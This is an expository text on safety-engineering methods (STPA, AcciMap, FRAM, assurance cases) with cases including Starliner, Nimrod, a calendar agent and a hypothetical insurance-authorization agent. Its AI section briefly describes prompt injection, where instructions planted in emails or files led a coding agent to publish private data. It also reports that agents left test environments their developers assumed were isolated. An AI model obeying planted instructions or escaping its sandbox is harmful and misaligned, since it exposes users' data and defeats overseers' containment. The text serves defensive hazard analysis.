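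Two or more arrows arriving at the same box in a diagram are a reason to ask about coordination. The generic company in the handbook has four departments at the same level, and everyone assumes they will coordinate projects among themselves, but nobody is responsible for doing so. The only person above all four is the company's president, who is unlikely to be the right person to do it.

Adding a second checker can make a system less safe. If a warrant holder knows that a safety office will also review a design, and the safety office knows that the warrant holder already has, both may review it less carefully. The assumption to record is that each checker would do the same work if the other didn't exist. Analysts could test it by asking each checker separately which problems they rely on the other to catch.

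### NASA's oversight of Starliner

In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner spacecraft carried two NASA astronauts to the International Space Station on its first flight with a crew. Five thrusters failed during the approach, and the spacecraft could no longer move forward. Controllers and crew got four of them working again and docked. NASA brought Starliner back without a crew, and the astronauts came home on a different spacecraft in March 2025.

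NASA was Boeing's customer, but it also decided whether Starliner was safe enough to carry its astronauts, which is much like a regulator's job. It appointed an independent team to investigate and published the team's report in February 2026. The Space Review's *We failed them* lists the three root causes that the team found:

- NASA took a hands-off approach early in the program, which kept it from gathering enough data and knowledge to accept the spacecraft.
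- Boeing's engineering was inadequate during the design phase, so the thrusters operated outside the conditions for which they were qualified.
- NASA's commercial crew program wanted two successful suppliers, and accepted more risk as a result.

The feedback from Boeing to NASA failed most clearly. NASA had bought Starliner largely as a service, and assumed it could judge the spacecraft while seeing less of its development than it would for a vehicle of its own. Boeing's oversight of its subcontractors was also weak, which left gaps in the testing of the hardware, according to SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026). NASA required Starliner to be able to leave orbit even after two failures. A serious flaw had kept the design from meeting this requirement since early development, but nobody identified it until shortly before the crewed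 flight.

More feedback would not have been enough. Thrusters had also failed on both earlier uncrewed flights, and tests before the first of those flights had shown that the thrusters might overheat. NASA had this information, but it accepted the risk and approved the flight without resolving the heating problem. In STPA's terms, this part of the failure was in the controller, NASA.

The team's 66 interviews help explain why. Witnesses commonly believed the program's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. Some felt NASA had to prove the spacecraft unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. For 41 months of the five years before the flight, the program was within six months of a planned launch date, so there was usually a reason to hurry.

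Coordination failed as well. The commercial crew program, the space station program and Boeing had overlapping roles, and it was unclear who had the authority to decide. NASA did not declare a mishap while Starliner was at the station. A member of the safety panel said later that declaring one promptly would have made the lines of authority much clearer.

Outside reviewers can miss such problems too. In early 2025, the same panel had commended NASA's handling of the mission (Tribou, *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*). The decision to bring Starliner back empty may have deserved that praise. But the panel had based its report on direct observation and on talks with managers, employees and contractors (Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, *Annual Report for 2024*, 2025). An analyst could accurately draw an arrow labelled "the safety panel reviews NASA"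 and still know little about what the panel would notice.

### Where a control diagram fits poorly

A control diagram works best for an organization where people have assigned duties and someone above them can enforce those duties. This is true of the chief engineer and the warrant holders, but not of many other people who affect a system's safety.

Unlike a thermostat, the people and organizations in an STPA control diagram may pursue aims of their own and look for ways around the rules. An analyst can write a scenario in which a manager approves a risky flight to protect a program, but the diagram doesn't help predict how that manager will respond to a new rule. A company facing a new inspection may fix the problem, hide it, move the work to a subcontractor or lobby for a different inspector, and each response would change the diagram.

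Some organizations that affect a system have no duty to it. For example, the rental company whose anti-theft devices stranded cars on the Washington ferries had no duty to the ferry operator and probably never thought about it. An analyst could draw the company as a controller of its cars, but would have no safety constraint to assign to it, and nobody in the diagram would have the authority to enforce one.

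A diagram also can't include an actor that doesn't exist yet. NASA designed its technical authority around a shuttle it owned, but later began paying companies to carry its astronauts in vehicles the companies owned. According to Military Aerospace, the safety panel found that these early contracts blurred the roles of NASA and industry and reduced NASA's ability to maintain enough technical oversight. An analyst in 2004 could at least have recorded the assumption that NASA would own the spacecraft it oversaw.

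### AcciMap and FRAM

Other researchers prefer methods that don't start from control. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, developed AcciMap in the 1990s for studying accidents. The analyst arranges the causes on levels, with government at the top, then regulators, the company, its managers and staff, and the physical events and surroundings. The analyst then draws lines to show how each cause contributed to others. The lines don't have to represent commands or feedback, so a budget cut or a storm can go on the map before anyone decides who should have controlled it.

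The psychologist Erik Hollnagel developed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which describes activities instead of controllers. For each activity, the analyst records its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing, then asks how ordinary variation in that activity could affect the others. Hollnagel argues that people constantly adjust their work to the conditions they face, and that the same adjustments produce both successes and accidents. On this view, an analyst who starts from assigned duties may describe the work as managers imagine it. For NASA's slow reviews, a FRAM analyst would ask what engineers normally do while waiting for an approval, and might find the workaround without first thinking of it as a violation.

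Two studies have compared STAMP, the accident model behind STPA, with AcciMap on real accidents. In *Systems-based accident analysis methods* (2012), Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter applied both, along with a method for classifying human error, to a flood in a New Zealand gorge that drowned six students and their teacher. The methods identified significantly different causes. In *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis* (2014), Underwood and Waterson compared STAMP and AcciMap on a train derailment at Grayrigg in England. They found that AcciMap presented its results more concisely, while STAMP reflected systems theory more clearly.

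The different causes found in the New Zealand study are a reason to use more than one method when the stakes are high. But both studies analyzed accidents that others had already investigated, so they don't show which method would find more unstated assumptions before an accident.

STAMP's proponents have replies to these criticisms, and their analysis covers more than formal commands. Leveson and Thomas, for example, look at what a company rewards and warn that bonuses for meeting deadlines can lower quality. Leveson also treats culture as a source of assumptions, although she acknowledges that the structure's design doesn't directly show it. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues also object in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2015) that two well-known schools of organizational research confuse reliability with safety, even though a company can reliably follow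 a dangerous procedure.

Leveson and Thomas say that STPA finds organizational risks much more effectively than the usual brainstorming by experienced employees. They give no figures, and outsiders can't check the cases because they are confidential. The claim is plausible for missing duties and missing feedback, because STPA's diagram gives analysts a specific place to look for them. It is less convincing for people who are trying to get around the rules, because STPA's four steps don't include a way to predict their behaviour, and neither do AcciMap and FRAM.

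### What an analyst can add

Interviews are the most obvious addition. Leveson and Thomas interview managers, engineers and, if possible, customers. They explain their goals, promise anonymity, ask simple questions, and let people steer the conversation. For a system that affects the public, it makes sense to also interview people who have no role in running it, including those who could lose something if it fails. It is useful to ask each group what they expect others to do. If passengers expect the regulator to test every boat, and the regulator expects the company to do it, the analyst has found a coordination assumption.

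A control diagram shows who influences whom but not how fast, so simulation can help with changes that build up slowly. In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues used system dynamics, which simulates feedback over time, to study the risks of NASA's new authority. Such a model could represent a loop in which a growing workload slows reviews, impatient engineers bypass them, and problems found late create more work. The results depend on the strength the modeller gives each link, which is often a guess.

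An analyst can also ask people to imagine that one assumption has already failed. Unlike in a premortem, the plan as a whole still appears to be working. For NASA's technical authority, the exercise might begin: "It is three years from now. Nobody has abolished the technical authority, but engineers have stopped asking it for approval. How did that happen, and who benefited?" Participants should include people with different aims, such as a program manager and a contractor, and each should say what they would do rather than what their job description requires.

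The premortem experiments give some reason to expect this to work, though the best of them concerned a torpedo fuse rather than an institution. The results will also depend on who takes part. A rental-car mechanic could have told the ferry operator about the anti-theft devices, but only if the operator had thought to invite one.

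## Analyzing AI agents and trained models

An analyst studying a safety official can read the official's job description and ask them how they make decisions. A trained model has no equivalent document, because engineers produce the model by adjusting a very large set of numbers until its outputs score well, and nobody writes down the rules it ends up following.

This affects each part of an STPA diagram. The Mars lander's software had one command that mattered, "disable thrusters". An AI agent, meaning a language model that can act through tools such as email and databases, has no practical limit on its commands, because it can send any email it can write. Thomas's formula for counting combinations is therefore little use, and analysts have to group the commands. But a group such as "send an email" contains both harmless and disastrous messages.

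The process model is also harder to examine in a trained model. An engineer could read the lander's code to see how it represented touchdown, but analysts mostly have to infer a trained model's process model from its behavior.

An AI agent's environment includes users, other agents and all the text the agent reads. In a control diagram, an incoming email is feedback, but if it contains "forward this to all your contacts", the model may treat that as a command. Almost any agent therefore relies on the assumption that nobody outside puts instructions in the text it reads. This assumption has already failed. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which planted instructions led a coding agent to publish private data.

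### A calendar agent

Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA to agents that use tools. Their example is an agent that resolves scheduling conflicts and can list calendar events, change an event and send an email. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting and the user agrees. The agent then emails the user's colleagues about the change and reveals the appointment, even though nobody attacked the agent and every tool worked.

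To anticipate such cases, the researchers turn stakeholders' values into losses, as in STPA's first step. From the losses they derive requirements, and then specifications that a program can enforce:

| | The user | Other people at the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| **Value** | Privacy | Timely communication |
| **Loss** | Private information leaks. | News of a change arrives late. |
| **Requirement** | Emails about an event contain only essential details, and nothing private unless the user authorizes it. | The agent promptly tells every other attendee about a change. |
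| **Specification** | Event details are private from anyone not attending, and so is anything derived from them. No email may contain data that is private from its recipient. | One email to every attendee must directly follow each change to an event. |

A model might not follow a requirement written in ordinary language. The specifications refer only to tool calls and labels on data, so a separate program can check each call before it runs. The program blocks some calls, requires others, allows some without asking, and asks the user about the rest. Doshi and colleagues prefer this to having a second model screen the emails, because that model might not recognize an appointment's title as sensitive.

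They tested the idea in Alloy, a tool that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. It quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the rules still let the agent move a meeting and notify people. The test covered only a formal model, and the researchers had not yet built the program into a working agent.

The result is another guarantee of the form "G, if A", where A includes the assumption that all data is labeled correctly. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, makes these labels optional. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring them, but someone still has to make sure the tool's supplier labels the data correctly. When the program asks the user to confirm something, the guarantee also depends on the user reading the question. The researchers point out that people who get too many of these requests stop paying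 attention.

There is also a gap between the second requirement and its specification. The agent can send an email, but it can't make a colleague read it before the meeting.

The example goes straight from losses to dangerous behaviour, without a control diagram or the four kinds of unsafe control action. Those steps might have exposed a coordination problem. If two attendees with conflicting schedules each have a calendar agent, one agent could move the meeting and the other could move it back. The second specification requires both agents to email everyone after every change.

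Doshi and colleagues limit their method to agents with one narrow task, because nobody can write precise requirements for an agent that might do anything. This limit is sensible, but it excludes the general-purpose agents that many people use.

### A drone that learned to fly

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward. The result is a policy, usually a neural network that turns observations directly into actions. It has no separate modules for navigation and steering that an analyst could diagram.

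In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) replace the control diagram with the phases of a mission. They train the policy on the whole mission but test it on one phase at a time. Their example is a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. It has to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and deliver within 0.5 metres of its target. They divide its mission into three phases: takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing.

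For obstacle avoidance, they list four unsafe control actions. The drone doesn't steer away from an obstacle, steers away when there is nothing to avoid, steers too late, or doesn't steer strongly enough. To find out when these happen, they disturb the simulation and look for patterns in the failures. The method specifies these ranges:

| What changes | Range |
|---|---|
| Sensors | Random noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.5, up to half the field of view blocked, delays of up to 5 frames |
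| Actuators | Delays of up to 5 time steps, random noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.5 |
| Surroundings | Wind of up to 40 miles per hour, fog from none to full density, moving obstacles |

The published results cover only wind and the arrangement of trees. With a single tree, the drone got past it every time in still air and in wind of 2.25 metres per second. Its success rate fell to 95% at 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90%. The researchers attribute most of the failures to steering by the wrong amount.

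They conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those it was trained in, with obstacles of the same size and wind of up to 4.5 metres per second. Their own results make this hard to accept, because even in still air the drone sometimes came within 0.25 metres of the tree, the first hazard on their list. They also flew only 20 flights in the baseline condition. Even if a drone succeeds in all 20 flights, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

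Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that people have to choose the phases, that the tests can miss rare cases, and that a real forest may differ from the simulated one. The tests show which conditions correlate with failures, but not why the network acts as it does. The researchers also added wind to the training and a penalty for flying too close, but left the results for later work.

The ranges are effectively a list of environment assumptions, because the tests provide no evidence about disturbances that nobody included. Random noise, for example, averages out over time, so it doesn't represent a position sensor that always reads half a metre too far to the left. Testing the phases separately also assumes that they don't overlap, but a drone landing in a forest may have to avoid a branch on the way down.

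### Products and the teams that build them

Most people encounter trained models inside products that many teams have worked on. Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues have studied what STPA adds to companies' existing methods for finding risks in such products.

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) began with interviews with 30 practitioners at six companies in mid-2022. The practitioners usually started by mapping possible harms, through free-form brainstorming, internal lists of questions and, when they had time, published research. Engineers also tested the models' measurable properties. The practitioners had no agreed definition of a risk, and it was often unclear who was responsible for assessing a component. After launch, companies had no rigorous way to find harms that users, journalists or outside auditors didn't report.

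In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied both STPA and the failure-based method FMEA to a text-to-image product. They analyzed the preparation of the training data, the combination of the model with its safety filters, and a filmmaker's use of the product. Each method happened to produce 47 entries. FMEA mostly found filters that removed too much or too little. STPA found those too, along with faults between teams. For example, the safety team might send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use. In another case, the product team adjusted the model without seeing what the filter on its output was blocking.

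The researchers write that, as far as they know, some of these findings were new to the literature. Companies may already know about some of the faults between teams without having published them, since they keep their internal processes confidential. But the practitioners' accounts suggest that nobody was looking for such faults systematically. Each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours, which is not much time for a product with many users. Some developers now have language models do part of this work, as in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026).

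A later study, *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), examines two medical systems as well as image generation. One of the medical systems is an algorithm that warns doctors when premature babies may have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An audit of the algorithm alone could find its accuracy acceptable, but a baby could still die because a doctor trusted a wrong warning or misunderstood a correct one. An analyst can find this hazard only by including the doctor in the analysis.

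The algorithm's place in the diagram depends on hospital policy. Its warning is feedback if doctors may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the algorithm is in effect controlling them. The hospital can change this policy without any change to the code, so "doctors are free to disagree with the warning" belongs in the assumption register.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon add a class of causal scenarios in which a model's abilities or uses change faster than its safeguards, for instance after retraining, and say that traditional STPA doesn't usually consider this. The claim seems a little strong, given how much attention Leveson pays to assumptions that become false over time, but the reminder is useful because a supplier can replace a model overnight. None of their three cases involves an agent that uses tools.

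### An agent that decides insurance requests

The following example is invented but involves real institutions. American health insurers often require prior authorization, meaning they won't pay for a treatment unless the doctor gets their approval first. In Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's own insurance for older and disabled people, insurers made 52.8 million of these decisions in 2024, according to the health policy research organization KFF (*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, 2026). KFF adds that the government began testing AI for some authorizations in its own program in January 2026.

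Suppose an insurer gives these decisions to an AI agent. The losses include harm to a patient who goes without treatment and money spent on unnecessary treatment. The main hazard is that a patient doesn't have approval for a treatment when they need it.

The federal agency that runs Medicare is at the top of the control structure. It sets rules and deadlines, and gets statistics from the insurers. Below it, the insurer's managers choose which treatments need authorization and set the agent's instructions. They see the agent's costs, its speed and the results of appeals. A contractor maintains the agent and can replace the underlying model. The agent can approve a request, refuse it, ask for more documents or refer it to a human reviewer. Its feedback is the text that clinics send.

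The doctor and patient are lower in the diagram, but they have their own commands. They can send a request, appeal, pay for the treatment themselves or give up. If the insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer.

Each of the four types gives at least one unsafe control action:

| Type | Unsafe control action | A possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the command | The agent refuses a treatment when the patient needs it. | The clinic's letter left out an earlier treatment that had failed. |
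| Doesn't give it | The agent doesn't refer a request to a human when the records contradict each other. | Its training rewarded finishing cases without help. |
| Too late | The agent approves a stay in a nursing facility after the hospital has sent the patient home. | It kept asking for a document that the clinic had sent to another office. |
| Stops too soon | The agent's approval for therapy ends while the patient still can't walk safely. | It approved 10 sessions out of 14 because most patients need only 10. |

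For the agent to avoid the hazard, at least these things have to be true of the world around it:

1. The records describe the patient's present condition. Clinics sometimes copy old notes.
2. Clinics don't write for the agent. Staff may learn which phrases win approval, and a clinic's own AI could learn this faster.
3. Doctors keep requesting treatments that the agent tends to refuse. If they give up, the refusal rate falls and the agent appears to have improved.
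4. Human reviewers read the case and don't simply accept the agent's suggestion.
5. Patients can safely wait for the decision.
6. Patients who are wrongly refused will appeal.
7. Somebody tells the contractor which refusals the insurer later reversed, and the contractor corrects the agent.
8. The regulator can see a pattern of wrong refusals in the statistics it gets.
9. Managers don't require authorization for more treatments because each decision has become cheap.
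10. Somebody tests the agent again before the contractor changes the model.

Public information already casts doubt on the fifth and eighth assumptions. For the fifth, KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives a median decision time of about a day in 2025, but insurers don't have to report how long the slower half took. The eighth is doubtful because the published figures combine all medical services, so the average can hide a high refusal rate for one treatment.

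### Checking whether patients appeal

The sixth assumption is critical because appeals are the main way to discover a wrong refusal. It is also easy to check. Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of those. So appeals corrected about 380,000 refusals, while about 3.6 million went unchallenged.

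This doesn't show that most of the 3.6 million were wrong. People have more reason to appeal when they have a good case, and some of the reversals probably happened because a clinic sent a missing document. But one can work out how good the unchallenged refusals would have to be for appeals to work as a safeguard. Let w be the share of them that an appeal would have reversed. Then the share of all reversible refusals that appeals actually caught is

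0.115 × 0.807 / (0.115 × 0.807 + 0.885 × w)

If w is 10%, appeals caught only about half of the wrong refusals. For appeals to have caught nine out of ten, w would have to be about 1.2%, compared with 80.7% among appealed refusals. For the gap to be that large, patients would have to be remarkably good at judging which refusals were wrong.

They probably aren't. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports a 2023 survey in which only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure. The same analysis found that people with plans from the government's online marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims. Those claims were for treatment patients had already received, so the figure isn't directly comparable.

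The results also vary by treatment, which an analyst who checked only the overall average would miss. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) reviewed requests to 19 Medicare Advantage organizations in June 2024. Patients and doctors appealed 18% of refusals for admission to skilled nursing facilities, and the insurers reversed 95% of those, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. For long-term care hospitals, the insurers reversed only 36%, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*.

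One contractor, naviHealth, handled half of the nursing facility requests. It refused 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers decided themselves, and insurers reversed 97% of its refusals on appeal. The inspector general questioned whether insurers were training and supervising their contractors properly, a concern close to the seventh assumption on the list.

These figures show that an insurer shouldn't use appeals to measure how often its AI agent is wrong. A manager who counted only the reversed refusals would divide 380,000 by 52.8 million and get an error rate of 0.7%. The figures cover all refusals, by people and machines, so they don't show how often an AI agent would be wrong.

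So the register entry for this assumption should already be marked "false". The insurer could have independent doctors review a random sample of unchallenged refusals every month to estimate w. It could also remove the agent's ability to refuse, so that the agent could only approve a request, ask for documents or refer the case to a person. A program outside the agent could enforce this limit, as in the calendar example. The fourth assumption would then matter much more, because every refusal would depend on a human reviewer who may have hundreds of cases to review and a suggested answer on the screen.

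### What the EU code requires of developers

In July 2025, the European Union published a voluntary code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, those that could pose what EU law calls systemic risks. Companies that sign it agree to follow a set process for identifying those risks.

They first list the risks that a model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They then analyze the nature and sources of each risk and decide which ones are systemic. Whatever the analysis finds, they must treat four risks as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also develop scenarios of how each risk they identify could happen.

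The code's list of possible sources includes features of a model's environment, such as its access to tools, the level of human oversight and interactions with other AI systems. But the code doesn't require a control diagram or a list of assumptions, and a company could satisfy its wording with a well-organized brainstorm. It would also do little to protect the patients in the insurance example, because it applies to the company that made the model, not the insurer, and the insurer's mistakes may never amount to a systemic risk.

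Simon Mylius observed in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) that the leading AI companies had published frameworks with thresholds for dangerous capabilities and corresponding safeguards, but that none described in detail a structured way to identify hazards. Companies revise these frameworks often, so a reader judging a current one can check which losses it starts from, how it derives scenarios from those losses, and where it records what the safeguards depend on.

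Developers' tests also rely on environment assumptions. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that agents had left test environments the companies had assumed were isolated.

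## Recording and challenging assumptions in an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will work as intended for a stated use in a stated environment. When the argument is about safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. If a developer assumes "our test environment is isolated", an assurance case can show which safety claims would fail if an agent got out, which a list of assumptions alone won't show.

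### Claims, arguments and evidence

Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Two common notations are GSN (Goal Structuring Notation) and CAE (Claims-Argument-Evidence). GSN originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, and a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club maintains its definition, *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). The table shows CAE in the form used in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* by Bloomfield and Rushby (2024).

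| | GSN | CAE |
|---|---|---|
| **What the writer asserts** | Goal | Claim |
| **How lower claims support a higher one** | Strategy | Argument |
| **Test results, analyses and so on** | Solution | Evidence |
| **What the writer takes as true** | Assumption | Claim marked as an assumption |
| **What a reasoning step needs in order to work** | Assumption attached to the strategy | Side-claim |
| **Background information** | Context | No separate element |

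For example, an engineer might argue that a system is safe because the design eliminates every hazard on a list. This argument holds only if the list includes every credible hazard. In GSN, the engineer can attach that condition as an assumption, whereas in CAE it would be a side-claim that the engineer would have to support with evidence.

The following GSN fragment, put into words, comes from a published example about an insulin pump:

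- **Main claim:** The pump is adequately safe for routine use.
- **Context for the claim:** The pump's design documents, definitions of "adequately safe" and "routine use", and details of the patients and the places where they will use it.
- **Strategy:** Argue over each credible hazard.
- **Context for the strategy:** A list of credible hazards.
- **Supporting claims:** The risks of low blood sugar, high blood sugar, electric shock, infection and allergic reaction are each under adequate control.

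This part of the diagram contains no assumption elements, but a reader who accepts the argument has to supply at least these:

1. The list of hazards is complete.
2. Controlling each hazard separately is enough. An infection can raise a patient's blood sugar, so two of the five hazards can arrive together.
3. The pump that a patient wears matches the design documents.
4. Patients live and behave as the documents describe.
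5. The insulin in the pump is the right strength and hasn't spoiled.

The example does include some of these in a separate argument about how confident to be in the first one. For instance, the evidence given there that patients wouldn't alter their pumps is that patients are generally responsible and that nobody had reported tampering, but people who tamper with a medical device may not report it.

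### The trouble with context

The pump's list of hazards appears as context. *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* (Graydon, 2014) shows that a reader can interpret a context element in several ways. Suppose a writer attaches a document called "control system definition" to the claim that a control system is safe. The writer may be asserting that the real system matches the document, which somebody would have to check. Or the document may just identify which system the claim is about, or offer further reading.

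The official definitions don't settle the question, and they contradict later guidance. The first edition of the GSN standard said that writers shouldn't use context for information meant to support a claim. But under an influential proposal for clearer safety arguments, which Graydon helped write, attaching a list of hazards as context amounts to claiming that the list is complete and correct. The pump argument depends on that claim.

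Graydon describes how a list of hazards could go unchecked when two people share a review. One reads the list as an explanation of a term and sees nothing to check. The other reviews a lower part of the argument, takes the list to be complete, and assumes that the first reviewer has confirmed it. The same can happen with a document about where and how people will use the system, which contains many environment assumptions.

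He proposes restricting context to definitions of the form "X: Y", so that a reader can replace the term with its definition without losing anything. Anything that has to be true becomes a claim. His version of the pump argument adds the claim "the hazard log contains all credible hazards". It also defines the pump as the device "as shipped to wholesalers" and routine use as use that follows the user's guide. These definitions are clearer, but they narrow the main claim, so the argument no longer covers a pump that overheats in a delivery van or a patient who never reads the guide.

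Under the 2021 standard, a context can still be either a reference or a statement, and a contextual statement makes an assertion. Anyone compiling an assumption register from a GSN diagram therefore has to copy out the assumption elements, and also open the documents that the context elements refer to and work out what the argument needs from each one.

### Where the argument stops

An assumption is easier to track if the writer uses GSN's assumption element, but the notation doesn't require anyone to check whether the assumption is true. The standard defines the element as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", and GSN's rules don't allow any supporting argument beneath it.

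GSN uses a hollow diamond to mark a claim without support, so reviewers can see that work remains. Assumptions get no such mark, so they look finished.

Software can make the problem worse. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes a tool that works out which claims in a case have full support. It scores a claim with nothing beneath it as "unsupported", but scores an assumption as "true". An engineer who is short of time could change a claim's score from "unsupported" to "true" by relabelling it as an assumption. The method requires a written justification for each assumption, but a person has to judge whether the justification is any good.

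In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), an assumption applies to everything below the point where the writer attaches it, and the writer doesn't have to repeat it. In a diagram with hundreds of boxes, an engineer working near the bottom may never see an assumption stated near the top.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

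The aircraft, a Nimrod, had a safety case, which its manufacturers had produced at a cost of several hundred thousand pounds. The judge who led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), later described the safety case's faults in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). The manufacturers had not dealt properly with 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. They had not involved anyone from the Nimrods' base, and very few people there knew that the safety case existed.

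Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the review's summary, which blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who already believe a system is safe have little reason to look hard for hazards. They can treat the safety case as paperwork and an open hazard as a minor unfinished task.

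The 30-year record also depended on an assumption about the environment, that future flights would be like past ones. This was false because the RAF had been flying its Nimrods much harder since the late 1990s, in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, while the aircraft grew older and harder to maintain. The record itself was less reassuring than it looked. Haddon-Cave says that fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had raised no alarm, and the people who repaired the aircraft could presumably have told the authors about leaks.

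He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that writers would think about managing risks instead of assuming safety. He also warned that GSN can encourage writers to assume safety, because the box at the top already contains the desired answer. One trap he listed, from an article by Tim Kelly, is a box with the claim that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated and a reference to a hazard log whose contents are less clear-cut.

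Requiring someone to write "30 years of flying shows that the aircraft is safe" as a step in the argument might have helped the Nimrod more than renaming safety cases, which probably wouldn't have saved it. An engineer could have questioned that step by asking what kind of flying it was. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. According to DE&S, a British defence body, the review also led to an independent regulator for military aviation.

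### Making every step deductive

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, propose a stricter way to write assurance cases. In ordinary practice, the lower claims in an argument often make the higher claim likely without guaranteeing it. Assurance 2.0 asks for steps in which the higher claim has to be true if everything below it is:

(supporting claims) ∧ (side-claim) ⇒ higher claim

This applies Michael Jackson's test for requirements to every step of a safety argument. Each conclusion must follow from the stated claims with no further knowledge of the world. In the pump example, the five claims about hazards don't guarantee that the pump is safe, so the writer has to add a side-claim such as "these are the only credible hazards, and controlling each one separately is enough". The side-claim makes the first two assumptions on the list above explicit, and somebody then has to support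 them.

If the writer doesn't yet know what a step is missing, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a placeholder side-claim that reads "something missing here". The placeholder has no evidence to support it, so the step remains visibly incomplete. If no deductive step seems possible, the writer has to acknowledge the gap and give it special attention.

The method also allows only five kinds of step. A writer can make a vague claim precise, divide a claim into parts, calculate a result, move from a claim about one thing to a claim about another, or bring in evidence. Each kind tends to need a particular sort of side-claim. Dividing a claim into parts, for example, usually needs a side-claim that no part is missing.

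For evidence, Assurance 2.0 asks how well it separates the claim from its opposite. One measure is the logarithm of

P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C)

where the top is the probability of seeing the evidence E if the claim C is true, and the bottom is its probability if C is false. The statistician I. J. Good developed it from wartime codebreaking. Applied to the Nimrod, it shows how little a clean record can prove. Suppose a flaw would destroy one aircraft in the fleet every 30 years on average. The chance of getting through 30 years without such a loss would still be about 37%. For a fleet without the flaw it would be 100%, so the record is only 2.7 times as likely if the aircraft is safe.

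A team can also use probabilities to decide where to work next. Bloomfield and colleagues estimate the doubt in a claim by adding up the doubts in everything that supports it. If a team is 99% sure of each of the pump's five hazard claims but only 95% sure of the side-claim, the total doubt is 5 × 1% + 5% = 10%. Half of that doubt comes from the chance that the list of hazards is incomplete, so another test of the pump's electrical insulation would reduce the total very little.

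This depends on someone noticing that a step isn't deductive. Software can check that the boxes connect properly, but a person has to judge whether the text in them justifies the conclusion.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a recorded doubt about a claim, a piece of evidence or a reasoning step. It can start as something as vague as "I think there's something missing here". In the tool that Bloomfield and colleagues describe, adding a defeater changes the score of the claim it affects from "true" to "unsupported", and the change spreads upwards to the main claim. The case can't be complete until someone has dealt with the doubt.

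The team can refute the defeater, uphold it and change the argument and perhaps the system, or accept it as a residual risk. Accepting it requires a written reason why the risk is tolerable.

A hypothetical defeater for the insulin pump shows how this can expose an environment assumption. Suppose a reviewer questions the claim that the risk of low blood sugar is under control. Air expands when the pressure around it falls, so a bubble in the pump's reservoir might push out extra insulin as the patient's aircraft climbs, and too much insulin causes low blood sugar. The argument depended on the unwritten assumption that the air pressure around the pump stays about the same.

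A rough calculation shows why the doubt should be resolved. The pressure in an airliner's cabin can fall to about three quarters of its sea-level value, so a bubble of 0.03 millilitres would grow to 0.04 and could push out 0.01 millilitres of insulin, which is one unit at the usual concentration. That amount might matter a lot to a small child, though little to most adults.

The manufacturer could put pumps in a pressure chamber and measure how much insulin comes out. If a valve stops the extra insulin, that refutes the defeater. If not, the manufacturer could redesign the reservoir, or tell patients to disconnect the pump before takeoff, which adds the assumption that they will remember. It could also accept the extra dose as a residual risk for adults, but would then need another solution for children.

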